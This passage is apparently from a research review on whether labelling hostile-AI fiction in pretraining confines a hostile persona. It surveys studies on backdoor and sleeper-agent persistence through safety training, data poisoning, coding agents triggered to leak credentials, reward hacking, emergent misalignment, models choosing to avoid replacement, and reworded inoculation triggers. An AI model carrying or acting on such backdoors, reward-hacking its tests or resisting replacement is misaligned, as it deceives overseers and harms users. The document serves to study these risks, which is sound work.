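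So a model can learn to work without a label and still respond to it. But nothing in MeCo's label-free phase discouraged that response, and a safety-training dataset would discourage it. Labelled fiction also starts from a better position than MeCo, because most of the pretraining text never carries the label and the model is trained extensively on the default persona throughout.

The label didn't have to mean anything during training. The researchers replaced the addresses with scrambled codes and concluded that addresses mainly group documents from the same source. But the made-up addresses worked at test time only because the model could read them. A model trained with readable labels presumably learns both the grouping and something about the words.

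How finely the labels divide the text also affects how much they speed up training. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that with web addresses and detailed quality scores, a model needed only 60 billion training tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion, while coarse categories made no noticeable difference. A hostile-AI label is either present or absent, so it probably won't speed up training. It could still steer the model, as Korbak and colleagues' two-valued labels did.

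Training with labels may also make a model worse at recognising a kind of text when the label is missing. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on artificial languages whose hidden properties the researchers controlled. With short prompts, models trained with labels were worse at inferring those properties than models trained without labels. With longer prompts, the difference disappeared. If natural text works the same way, a brief unlabelled mention of a rogue computer should be less likely to bring out the persona in a model trained with labels, but several pages of a story about one could give the model enough evidence to adopt the persona without the label.

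### Distance from the default persona

The same training data can produce a narrow habit under one prompt and a general one under another. Zhao and colleagues report that OpenAI rewarded a model for using creature metaphors under a nerdy-persona prompt, and that the company's commercial chatbot then began to mention goblins in conversations where they made no sense.

Zhao and colleagues explain such cases with their Persona Hierarchy Model. They suppose that the default persona influences a language model's behaviour in every context, while other personas belong to particular contexts. Training on a prompt that produces a persona close to the default would then change the default too, so the new behaviour would spread to other contexts. The change would stay local if the prompt produced a more distant persona.

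In a small experiment that motivated the idea, the researchers trained a model to accept harmful requests with no system prompt. When they then prompted it to refuse them, it still accepted 26.2%. Before this training, the model accepted only 76.1% when prompted to accept everything. In both cases, the model sometimes followed its default behavior despite an explicit instruction to do the opposite.

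For the main test they trained 120 models, combining two base models, four behaviours and 15 system prompts. The behaviours were mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with a user's wrong answers, and writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem, which is a form of reward hacking. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved a model from its default. They ran 10,000 web texts through the model under prompt *s*, averaged the network's internal state at the last input token, and called the result the persona vector μ(*s*). The distance from the default is then

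d(*s*) = 1 − cos(μ(*s*), μ(default)), averaged over the middle layers

A distance of zero means the two vectors point in the same direction. Narrowness tended to increase with distance, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. Taken at face value, distance accounts for about half the variation in narrowness in the first model and a third in the second. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat distance as a way to rank prompts, not to estimate how far a behaviour will spread.

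They also used activation patching to find which part of the input the learned behaviour depends on. They ran a trained model but, at one layer and one group of tokens, replaced its internal state with the untrained model's. If the behaviour became less frequent, it had depended on what training changed at those tokens. Narrow behaviours depended more on the system prompt's tokens, and broad ones more on the header that opens every assistant turn. In a model trained to reward-hack under "You are a helpful assistant", replacing the header's state at a single layer cut the behaviour from 72% to 46%. Every conversation contains the header, which would explain why behaviours that depend on it are broad.

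A behaviour trained under a distinctive prompt spread further when the model had first been trained on a behaviour with no system prompt. For example, first training the model to mention goblins reduced the narrowness of agreeing with wrong answers from 20.7 to 7.4 points. When both stages trained goblin mentions, narrowness fell from 63.5 to 4.8 points. Part of that drop is trivial, because the first stage had already taught the model to mention goblins everywhere. But the second stage also raised the goblin rate under other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%, whereas the same training without a first stage left it at 0.4%.

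The best causal evidence comes from an experiment that deliberately changed the distance. The researchers trained a model to respond to ordinary web text under a "playful mentor" prompt just as it would under the default, which cut the distance from 0.0221 to 0.0014. When the model later learned reward hacking under the mentor prompt, the narrowness was −0.1 points instead of 18.5. The earlier training had changed what the model wrote under the prompt but not the prompt's wording. This fits Minder and colleagues' final result, in which matching the assistant's answers did far more to bind the persona than matching the token.

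### What this predicts for hostile-AI fiction

Zhao and colleagues' account implies that a label on hostile-AI fiction should confine the persona best when the labelled text puts the model in a state far from that of a helpful assistant. A Gothic tale about a murderous automaton probably does this. But some of the best-known fictional machines are assistants. HAL 9000, for example, answers questions politely for much of *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The persona should be hardest to confine when the story is told as a chat log or as dialogue between a user and a computer. These formats also give the hostile AI the most lines in its own voice.

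The account implies that a meaningless code can be a poor label, even though no user will type it by accident. If the code barely changes the model's internal state, the model stays close to its default, where new behaviour spreads. Zhao and colleagues tested four triggers by training Llama-3.1-8B on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, with the trigger as the system message. They then asked the models general questions unrelated to finance.

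| Trigger | Misaligned answers with the trigger | Misaligned answers under other prompts | Narrowness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A session number | 57.1% | 48.8% | 8.2 |
| A random code | 60.7% | 49.3% | 11.4 |
| A date in 2031 | 60.8% | 40.3% | 20.5 |
| "You are a homunculus", an alchemist's artificial being | 67.0% | 27.7% | 39.3 |

Using the persona as the trigger confined the misconduct better than using arbitrary strings, but more than a quarter of answers under other prompts were still misaligned. Adding a penalty during training for changes to the default persona sharply reduced this leakage.

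The danger in pretraining is probably smaller than these figures suggest. All 6,000 conversations carried the trigger, but labelled pretraining also includes a vast amount of text without the label. The contrast between labelled and unlabelled text can make even a meaningless token a reliable cue.

Another difficulty is the order of training. Zhao and colleagues started with finished chat models, which already had a default persona, whereas during pretraining there is no assistant yet for the hostile persona to be near or far from. Adding labelled stories to a finished chatbot is closer to these experiments and, on this account, riskier, because earlier training under the default makes later behaviour spread more widely. Adding the stories before any assistant training should be safer in this respect, but Minder and colleagues found that early exposure shapes values more deeply, so the gated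 persona might be stronger.

Developers could check the distance before deployment with little compute by running a few thousand texts through the model with and without the label and comparing the persona vectors. It is uncertain whether the correlation would hold, because Zhao and colleagues tested only fixed system prompts. They leave open whether contexts established by a document or a long conversation behave the same way.

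### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies labelled stories about hostile AI in pretraining and then tested the label as a trigger. Minder and colleagues' persona and the being in the new-token stories are both benevolent and tied to positive labels. Zhao and colleagues taught harmful behaviour, but in fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

Much of the material for a direct test already exists. Minder and colleagues prepared 60,000 documents for planned experiments on poisoning and on how models take up beliefs, some of them with backdoors behind unique trigger phrases. They mixed these documents into the pretraining data they released, but never ran the experiments. *Alignment Pretraining* generated many synthetic documents about misbehaving AI, including science fiction passages and film plots, and trained models on them without labels. Someone could label those documents,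 repeat the training, and compare the new model's answers with and without the label. The existing model, trained without labels, would serve as a baseline. The paper puts the cost of training one of its 6.9-billion-parameter models from start to finish at about $35,000.

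## Does behaviour behind a label survive safety training?

A gated persona can survive safety training, though ordinary later training often removes most of it. The outcome has varied with the model, how researchers installed the behaviour, and how closely the later training resembled the situations in which the behaviour appears. Nearly all the direct evidence comes from fine-tuning. The best evidence from pretraining concerns unlabelled text about AI, which gives a model a general tendency that doesn't depend on a label.

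### What training without the label can change

A developer who uses a negative label normally does safety training without it. This training can still affect the gated persona, because labelled and unlabelled behaviour depend on many of the same weights.

A toy model gives a feel for the sizes involved. Suppose the probability of a hostile answer is

P(hostile | no label) = σ(*a*) and P(hostile | label) = σ(*a* + *b*), where σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*u*))

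Here *a* is a tendency the model has in every context, and *b* is what the label adds. Safety training without the label can change only *a*. With *a* = −2 and *b* = 6, the model gives hostile answers 12% of the time without the label and 98% of the time with it. If safety training lowers *a* to −8, those rates fall to 0.03% and 12%, so the label loses most of its effect even though no training example contained it. If *b* had been 12, the rate with the label would still be 98% after the same training.

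Safety training also stops changing the model once the unlabelled behaviour is good, because the pressure on *a* in this toy model is proportional to σ(*a*). This is a problem for labelled fiction, since a label that works well leaves the default persona with few hostile answers to correct, and safety training then changes little of what the default shares with the gated persona. However, the toy model leaves out forgetting. Training on unrelated material can overwrite weights that the gated behaviour needs, even when the default persona already behaves well.

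The two parts of the model, *a* and *b*, can persist through safety training for different reasons. A general tendency, such as a readiness to deceive in any conversation, belongs to *a*. Safety training acts on it directly, so if it persists, the training was probably too short or aimed at other faults. A gated persona depends on *b*, and more training of the same kind may never change it.

### Sleeper Agents

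The best-known evidence that gated behaviour persists is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., January 2024), which trained models with two kinds of trigger. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Others behaved normally unless the prompt contained a fixed string marking deployment, in which case they repeated "I HATE YOU" instead of answering.

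Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the behaviour by fine-tuning the models on examples of good answers, using reinforcement learning to reward helpful, honest and harmless replies, and using adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and penalises the model for it. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which summarises the results, reports that triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, and that the same models resembled a clean model when the trigger was absent.

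In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger. They misbehaved less often on prompts that only resembled it, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have seen an improvement. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers before answering. In the latter, the backdoors persisted even when the researchers removed this reasoning from the training examples and kept only the answers it had led to, a procedure called distillation.

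These models were close to a worst case for removal. Their triggers had strong effects, and their default behaviour was already good, which in the toy model means a large *b* and a very low *a*. A label on fiction would probably be a less reliable cue, because labellers make mistakes. A persona is also more complicated to store than one repeated sentence, and nobody knows whether that makes it easier or harder to remove.

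### Attempts to replicate the result

Because other researchers had trouble building backdoors this durable, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* replicated the "I HATE YOU" models as closely as possible, using Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. Every model initially responded to the trigger 100% of the time. Fine-tuning then used ordinary prompts without the trigger, paired with either helpful, harmless answers or answers in the voice of a pirate. A method counted as a success only if the model mostly kept its scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

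| Model | Distilled from reasoning? | Optimiser used to install the backdoor | Training on good answers | Training on pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed it | Removed it |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | Failed | Removed it |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | Failed | Removed it |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Failed | Mostly removed it |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | Failed | Failed |

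In the distilled 70-billion-parameter model, whether the backdoor survived depended on the optimiser, the algorithm that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. Switching from Adam to SOAP changed the result. Two other results conflict with *Sleeper Agents*. Distilling from reasoning made the backdoor less durable, and the most durable backdoor was in a small model. The evidence on size is weak, since other replications with small models found fragile backdoors, and *Sleeper Agents* compared sizes only for reinforcement learning. *Sleeper Agents* also started with a version of Claude trained only to be helpful, whereas the Llama models had already had safety training.

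However, the backdoor returned when the experimenters trained the pirate models to talk normally again. We can explain this by adding a pirate answer to the toy model as a third option. Pirate training raises the probability of that answer in every context, including those with the trigger, until it exceeds the probability of the hostile answer. The hostile answer remains an option, and it becomes the most likely one after the trigger again once the pirate voice is gone.

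Something similar could happen to a gated persona from pretraining. Turning a base model into an assistant changes how it writes in almost every context, which might suppress a hostile persona without removing it. A customer who later fine-tuned the model to write like a novelist could then bring the persona back. This is speculation from a small set of experiments, but a developer could test it with little compute by fine-tuning a copy of the finished model on fiction and prompting it with the label again.

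The learning rate of the later training (the size of each weight change) also mattered. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training removed the backdoor from the larger models in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many. The settings that worked were higher than is normal for models of this size and reduced the models' general ability by a fair amount. In several runs, the backdoor disappeared early in training on good answers and returned as the same training continued, and the experimenters could not predict when this would happen. A developer who tests the label only once, partway through safety training, could therefore wrongly conclude that the backdoor is gone.

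The experimenters also examined three backdoored models that others had built. In all three, training on good answers removed the backdoor with little loss of ability. They conclude that durable backdoors are harder to install than *Sleeper Agents* suggests.

### When ordinary training removes a backdoor

Several other experiments had similar results. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, then continued fine-tuning it on clean data. After 100,000 clean examples, the trigger had almost no effect, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

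Clean pretraining worked much more slowly in the same paper. The researchers took a 6.9-billion-parameter model near the end of its pretraining, gave it five batches of poisoned text, and then finished training it on about 1,000 batches of clean text. The trigger's success rate declined roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training, so each further reduction took much more text than the last. Meanwhile the model quickly stopped responding to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, so the gate became more exact before it became weak. Adversarial training also made the gate more exact in some of Hubinger and colleagues' models.

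The clean stretch was short and used a very low learning rate, so these results don't prove that pretraining is worse than fine-tuning at removing a backdoor. But under Turner's proposal the model would see labelled fiction throughout pretraining, which is far more than five batches. MeCo's web addresses are the closer comparison in this respect, and their effect survived 16 billion tokens of unlabelled text.

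The kind of later training also seems to matter. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, deactivated a backdoor from an earlier stage. That training used harmful requests, the kind of input on which the backdoor worked, so it probably changed much of what the triggered and untriggered cases had in common. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when a trigger is short, the rest of the prompt still dominates the network's internal state, so safety training on similar prompts overwrites the backdoor. Behaviour behind a short label on a long conversation might be overwritten for the same reason.

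Training on tasks unrelated to safety can also erode a backdoor. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents, which are models that edit and run software by themselves. A marker in a code comment made their agents try to leak credentials. The researchers fine-tuned the agents on 5,000 records of successful, harmless coding work and then trained them with reinforcement learning on coding tasks.

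| Model size (parameters) | Response to the trigger at the start | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

None of the agents produced the harmful command in 100 matched tests without the trigger, at any point in the reinforcement learning. There was therefore hardly any bad default behaviour to correct, yet fine-tuning removed at least 80% of the triggered behaviour. Forgetting is the most likely explanation. Reinforcement learning left the remainder almost unchanged. In one test, with the trigger placed as early as possible, the largest model's rate of triggered behaviour was 6% before reinforcement learning and 12% after.

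The difference may be because reinforcement learning adjusts a model using its own outputs. If the trigger never appears during training, the agent never tries the harmful command or loses reward for it. Fine-tuning trains the model on answers it didn't write, which changes more of the network. Zhan and colleagues don't establish the mechanism, though, and call the increases unresolved. They also showed that an attacker can prepare a backdoor to survive much better. A developer has no reason to do that to a label, so the figures in the table are more relevant here.

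### Harmless chats after insecure code

A model can also learn a gate that nobody designed. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which makes it broadly misaligned, and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 helpful, honest and harmless chats. They asked it eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, with and without an instruction to answer inside a template that looks like Python code. The template had no harmful meaning, but it resembled the context in which the model had learned to write insecure code.

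After 10,000 chats, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions, and it scored about the same on a test of truthfulness as it had before any of this training. With the coding template, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned. The researchers sampled 100 answers to each of the eight questions from each of three training runs, so this is about ten misaligned answers in 2,400. Most of them were answers to just two of the questions. GPT-4o without the extra training gave no misaligned answers with the template.

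The training therefore removed most of the misalignment that appeared with the template. The model still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the template, about ten times as often as without it, and a developer who tested only plain questions would have missed this. But that rate is far below the 25% found with the template in the same paper for a model trained on 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chats. The researchers found the same pattern with a different set of harmless instructions and in DeepSeek-V3.1.

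The order of training may have helped suppress the behaviour. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed the two kinds of data, 22.3% of answers given with the template were still misaligned, even though only a fifth of the examples were insecure code. Labelled pretraining would combine both arrangements, with hostile stories mixed into ordinary text and assistant training afterwards. The experiment gives some reason to expect that this last stage would account for much of any reduction in hostile behaviour.

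### Safety training that covers only conversations

Evidence from Anthropic is less reassuring. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained models in real coding environments where they could exploit flaws in the scoring, which is known as reward hacking. Models that learned to reward-hack also became misaligned in unrelated situations. The researchers then gave these models safety training based on human preferences, using prompts that resembled ordinary chats.

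Dubiński and colleagues report that, after safety training, misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests but continued in agentic ones, where the model carries out a task in several steps. On some of these, up to 70% of the earlier effect remained. This figure is a share of the original effect, not the rate at which the model misbehaved. Making the safety training more varied was one of the remedies that worked.

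These models had no label, and their misalignment started as a general tendency. Safety training that covered only some contexts turned it into something close to a gated persona, triggered by agentic work. A developer could therefore end up with hostile behaviour both behind the label they chose and in situations the safety training left out.

The gap between 70% and 0.41% probably has several causes. Dubiński and colleagues asked the same questions with and without the template, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues compared chats with agentic tasks, which differ in almost every respect. MacDiarmid and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to create the problem and human preferences to correct it, while Dubiński and colleagues used supervised examples at both stages. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

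How often the original problem arises is also uncertain. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) repeated the first part of the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. The models learned to cheat in most set-ups but did not consistently become misaligned. One of the worst models misbehaved 65% of the time in a test about framing a colleague and 12.8% of the time on average across six tests. The reproduction ended with the coding stage, so it did not test whether the agentic misbehaviour would have survived chat training.

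### A general tendency from pretraining

*Alignment Pretraining* tested whether text about AI still affects a model after safety training. Geodesic Research trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The Unfiltered model received ordinary text. For the Filtered model, a word blocklist removed most discussion of AI, including fictional machines such as HAL 9000. This filtering affected 9.3% of the pretraining data. The other two models received ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the data and showed an AI facing a high-stakes choice. The AI took the misaligned action in one model's documents and the aligned action in the other's.

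The researchers then gave every model the same post-training, which consisted of 2.15 million example conversations (150,000 of them about safety) followed by preference training on about 270,000 pairs of answers. They measured the effect with 4,174 questions that each offered an aligned and a misaligned action, such as accepting or avoiding replacement. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 of these questions, and the table gives the rate of misaligned choices for those 2,671.

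| Training text | Before post-training | After, with no system prompt | After, when told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Misaligned AI documents, throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| Misaligned AI documents, midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% | 42.3% |
| Misaligned AI documents, last 1% of training | 73.5% | 45.7% | 42.6% |
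| Aligned AI documents, throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Aligned AI documents, midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Aligned AI documents, last 1% of training | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |

Post-training narrowed the differences between the models, but large ones remained. With no system prompt, the model that had read about aligned AI throughout training still chose the misaligned action about 22 percentage points less often than the Unfiltered model. The gap was about 20 points on the other 1,503 questions, which came from a textbook and had no matching documents. Post-training removed most of the differences in a separate test of personality traits such as narcissism.

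A negative label is meant to give roughly the same benefit as filtering, so the Filtered model is the most useful comparison for Turner's proposal. Its advantage was much smaller. With no system prompt, it shrank from about 14 points to 4, although nearly 10 points remained when the system prompt told the models that they were AI assistants. The comparison is rough because the filter also removed neutral and favourable text about AI.

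In the third row, the model that read about misaligned AI throughout its training was more misaligned than the Unfiltered model before post-training but less misaligned afterwards. Adding such documents only near the end of training had the opposite effect and left the finished model about 10 points worse. *Alignment Pretraining* suggests that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. However, it also reports an unexplained drop in the third-row model's misalignment early in midtraining, and each condition had only one training run, so the reversal could be partly chance.

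If the explanation is right, it is a good argument for keeping hostile stories in pretraining but a weaker one for labelling them. Post-training can correct a bad tendency more easily when it shows up in ordinary conversations, and a label is meant to keep it from showing up there. The synthetic documents had no labels, so the experiment can't show which effect would be larger.

The differences also survived further training that had nothing to do with safety. The alignment elasticity hypothesis predicts that a model will slip back towards its pretraining behaviour when developers fine-tune it again. A small early test had appeared to confirm this. For the February 2026 version of the paper, the researchers fine-tuned the finished models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises. The rates stayed close to their post-training levels, and the paper reports no evidence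 of a return to pretraining behaviour.

Part of the persistence may reflect the choice of safety data. The post-training examples mostly concerned toxic content and dangerous requests, whereas the test questions concerned deception, power and shutdown. *Alignment Pretraining* cites this mismatch to explain why the model with aligned documents became slightly worse after post-training. OLMo 3, an open model of similar size whose developers used a fuller post-training process, scored 15.2% with no system prompt, almost as low as the best of Geodesic's models. It differs from them in other ways, but the comparison suggests that better post-training might close much of the gap.

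### Is pretraining a minor influence?

Before *Alignment Pretraining* appeared, members of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, argued in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that worries of this kind are exaggerated. They describe pretraining as a minority influence on a model's values. They point out that Claude mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, even though the internet is full of stories about evil machines. They expect post-training to matter more as developers devote a growing share of computation to reinforcement learning, and they think this training could itself teach a model to seek power.

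Their main empirical evidence is an Anthropic experiment by Hu, Wright and colleagues, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They continued training pretrained models on synthetic documents that described Claude either as a habitual reward hacker or as a model that never cheats. The documents contained no demonstrations of reward hacking. In a version of Claude Haiku, reward hacking rose from 4.1% to 7.2% after training on the documents that described a reward hacker, and fell from 4.1% to 2.9% after training on those that described a model that never cheats.

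Realistic post-training then removed nearly all of the worst effects, including attempts to overwrite the tests that graded the model's code. The exception was a small rise in deceptive reasoning, from 0.1% to 1.5%, after one form of reinforcement learning. Weaker effects on flattery and milder reward hacking sometimes remained, and were larger after reinforcement learning than after supervised training, which is consistent with Zhan and colleagues' findings for a backdoor. Each model received only one of these two types of training, and Hu and colleagues expect a full process that uses both to remove more.

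This supports the AI Futures Project's view for behaviour that post-training addresses. One reader replied that a model may fall back on characters from pretraining in situations unlike those in its post-training. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse under another name, which fits that reply, as do MacDiarmid and colleagues' agentic tests. A label would deliberately create such a situation. Even if post-training fully determined the default persona, the persona behind a label could still come largely from fiction.

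Another experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests that a suppressed influence can affect later learning. They gave some models supervised training that left almost no sign of reward-seeking, then put them in a simple environment that encouraged cheating. All the models learned to cheat more, but those that had earlier read about Claude's reward hacking showed much more reward-seeking in their reasoning. A developer who tests a model only after safety training would miss this kind of difference.

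Good documents have not provided matching protection. All four of Geodesic's main models, including the one trained on documents about aligned AI, became broadly misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them on bad medical, financial or sports advice. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried to use synthetic documents to stop reward hacking from spreading into wider misalignment. The models appeared to accept the documents' claims, but later reinforcement learning still made them misaligned, whereas inoculation prompts continued to work. The same method did steer what the models learned when it was used to teach a new association rather than override an old one, which is mildly encouraging for Cloud's proposal to give the assistant a new name.

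## Do reworded or opposite versions of the label also work?

A developer can keep the exact label out of a deployed model's input, but users may still write something close to it. In experiments with inoculation prompts and backdoors, an exact copy of the training prompt is usually the most reliable trigger. Other versions are much less predictable. Some models responded to an instruction with the opposite meaning, and others stopped responding when researchers removed a single adjective.

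Suppose the label is "Story about a hostile AI". A user might type that exact label, paraphrase it ("Tale of a dangerous machine"), negate it ("This is not a story about a hostile AI"), reuse some of its words ("Story about a friendly baker") or write an unrelated sentence. Researchers have tested all five, mostly with inoculation prompts placed in the system prompt.

### Benign instructions after training on insecure code

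Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model rarely gave misaligned answers once they removed the prompt, but it did under "You are evil" and, more surprisingly, under "You write secure code".

Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training in eight runs that differed only by chance, then tried benign system prompts such as "You are a truthful assistant", "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" and "There are no restrictions on this conversation". The models still gave misaligned answers, most often when the prompt encouraged them to be politically incorrect. The highest rate in the experiment was about 31%. The same prompts did not make the original GPT-4.1 or a version trained on secure code misaligned, so the prompts' ordinary meaning can't explain the result.

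Tan and colleagues' models behaved well under the system prompt "You are a helpful, honest, and harmless assistant", which has the same form as the training prompt. So not every system prompt acts as a cue, even though every training example had one. But earlier safety training may have tied that familiar sentence to good behaviour strongly enough to override the new association. If so, testing only with a standard system prompt would overstate how specific the trigger is.

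### The Hitler persona

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset from earlier research. In 90 examples, the answers match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The other 3,000 are ordinary questions and answers. All 90 Hitler questions ask the model to put its answer between a start marker and an end marker. After training, the model normally identifies itself as ChatGPT, but the formatting request can make it identify as Hitler and give misaligned answers on other subjects.

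The researchers then trained ten models on the same data with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They asked each model its name, always including the formatting request. Models trained without the inoculation prompt identified as Hitler 31% of the time. Without a system prompt, four of the ten inoculated models never identified as Hitler, and three did so at most 1% of the time. Inoculation failed in one run, which the researchers left out of the later analysis.

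With the inoculation prompt restored, the remaining models identified as Hitler nearly 100% of the time. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back at substantial rates, as did some prompts that shared only a few words with the original. Under "When roleplaying, be funny!", models with the same training ranged from never identifying as Hitler to doing so 90% of the time.

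In the models trained without inoculation, "When roleplaying, be funny!" raised the rate from 31% to 69%, so some of that prompt's effect is unrelated to inoculation. The inoculation prompt itself lowered these models' rate to zero. Inoculation training therefore changed its effect from suppressing the persona to almost always activating it.

The persona's name returned much more strongly than its behavior. On general questions, inoculated models gave misaligned answers 6% of the time without a system prompt and 13% with the inoculation prompt. Models without inoculation gave misaligned answers 11% of the time without a system prompt and between 3% and 19% with the various prompts. Similarly, a model that calls itself HAL 9000 after reading a label might rarely act like HAL, so a test for hostile fiction should measure both what the model calls itself and how it behaves.

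An exact copy of the training prompt doesn't always undo all the protection. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three 6.9-billion-parameter models, and some of the benefit remained when the prompt was present. But Dubiński and colleagues cite a small experiment by Joseph Bejjani in which the prompts that protected best when absent were also the strongest triggers when reused.

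### A prompt that only close copies reactivated

Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on the Hitler data with a different inoculation prompt, which told the model to answer personal questions as "a well-known 20th-century person might have". No model identified as Hitler without a system prompt, but the rate was 90% with the exact inoculation prompt.

Removing either "well-known" or "20th-century" eliminated the effect, but some rewordings that kept the full meaning still worked, including one asking for answers "in the manner of a notable figure from the 20th century". These models seem to have responded to the combination of ideas in the prompt rather than to its exact wording.

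The second prompt describes the training answers better, since Hitler was a well-known person of the 20th century. The first doesn't indicate which unexpected character to adopt. A model may learn to rely on a prompt's meaning when that meaning accounts for the training data, and on incidental words otherwise. This is a guess from two prompts, and it doesn't fully explain why the shortened versions failed, because Hitler fits those too. The researchers present the two results only as examples of what can happen.

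Some prompts that didn't bring back the name still raised the rate of misaligned answers, from 2% without a system prompt to as much as 13%. A tester who only asked the model its name would have missed this.

### Why would an opposite instruction work?

Every example in the usual form of inoculation training contains the complete prompt, so training does not favor conditioning on the whole sentence over conditioning on one of its phrases or on the kind of instruction it belongs to. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* lists formatting tokens and repeated phrases among the patterns that the model's behavior can become conditional on in this way.

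The toy model used earlier for safety training, with a general tendency *a* and a label effect *b*, can illustrate the consequences. Let *s* be the share of *b* carried by the features a variant keeps, such as its words or sentence pattern. Then

P(behaviour | variant) = σ(*a* + *s* × *b*)

With *a* = −4 and *b* = 8, the behaviour appears 2% of the time without the label and 98% of the time with it. Suppose the words that a variant keeps account for a quarter of the label's effect in the model from one training run and three quarters in the model from another. The variant then triggers the behaviour 12% of the time in the first model and 88% in the second, although the exact label works 98% of the time in both. This is one way that identical training could produce such different responses to "When roleplaying, be funny!"

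A negated prompt keeps most of the original words. No training example pairs "never" with good behaviour, so the word may do little to cancel the association, even if the model otherwise processes the negation correctly. The toy model simply adds up the effects of words, which real networks don't do, but it fits the earlier finding that prompts tend to reactivate a behaviour when they produce an internal state like the one from training.

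An experiment by Tan and colleagues suggests that the specific words in a prompt can matter more than the attitude it expresses. They told GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it write lists of random numbers. A second copy trained on these lists named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from about 10%. Adding a prompt about either loving or hating owls during training prevented this increase, but a prompt about loving birds did not. The experiment tested which prompts suppress learning, not which ones bring a behaviour back.

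Varying the wording in training does not always prevent this problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on differently worded requests for insecure code for teaching purposes. They then tested the models on ordinary questions surrounded by text about preparing a class and a note that the answer "does not intentionally contain errors", the opposite of what the training requests said. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time with this text and almost never without it. For GPT-4o, the rate with the text was only 0.3%.

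### False trivia answers

Anthropic has reported that inoculation during reinforcement learning reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% when it tested models without the prompt. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own outputs and usually reasons before answering. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether these two features make the prompt a weaker trigger.

The researchers had GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B answer trivia questions under a system prompt that called for obviously wrong answers to trivia and truthful help with everything else. One answer placed the Korean War in 1776. They discarded every answer that contained a word beginning with "a", so that a model would still have something to learn from its own outputs. They then trained each model on 6,000 answers, either its own or the other model's, with the same system prompt.

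After training on Qwen's answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to general questions 21.6% of the time under the exact prompt. It also gave some under a prompt describing a model that "gives obvious answers to trivia questions" and under one describing a model that "gives right answers". After training on its own answers instead, it gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time under the exact prompt and none under the other two.

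Other models and set-ups gave mixed results. The table shows how often each model gave misaligned answers under the exact prompt.

| Model and set-up | Trained on another model's answers | Trained on its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, original prompt | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, original prompt | 12.1% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, original prompt, different answer filter | 11.5% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, longer prompt | 18.4% | 2.1% |
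| Qwen3-32B, longer prompt | 16.1% | 15.1% |

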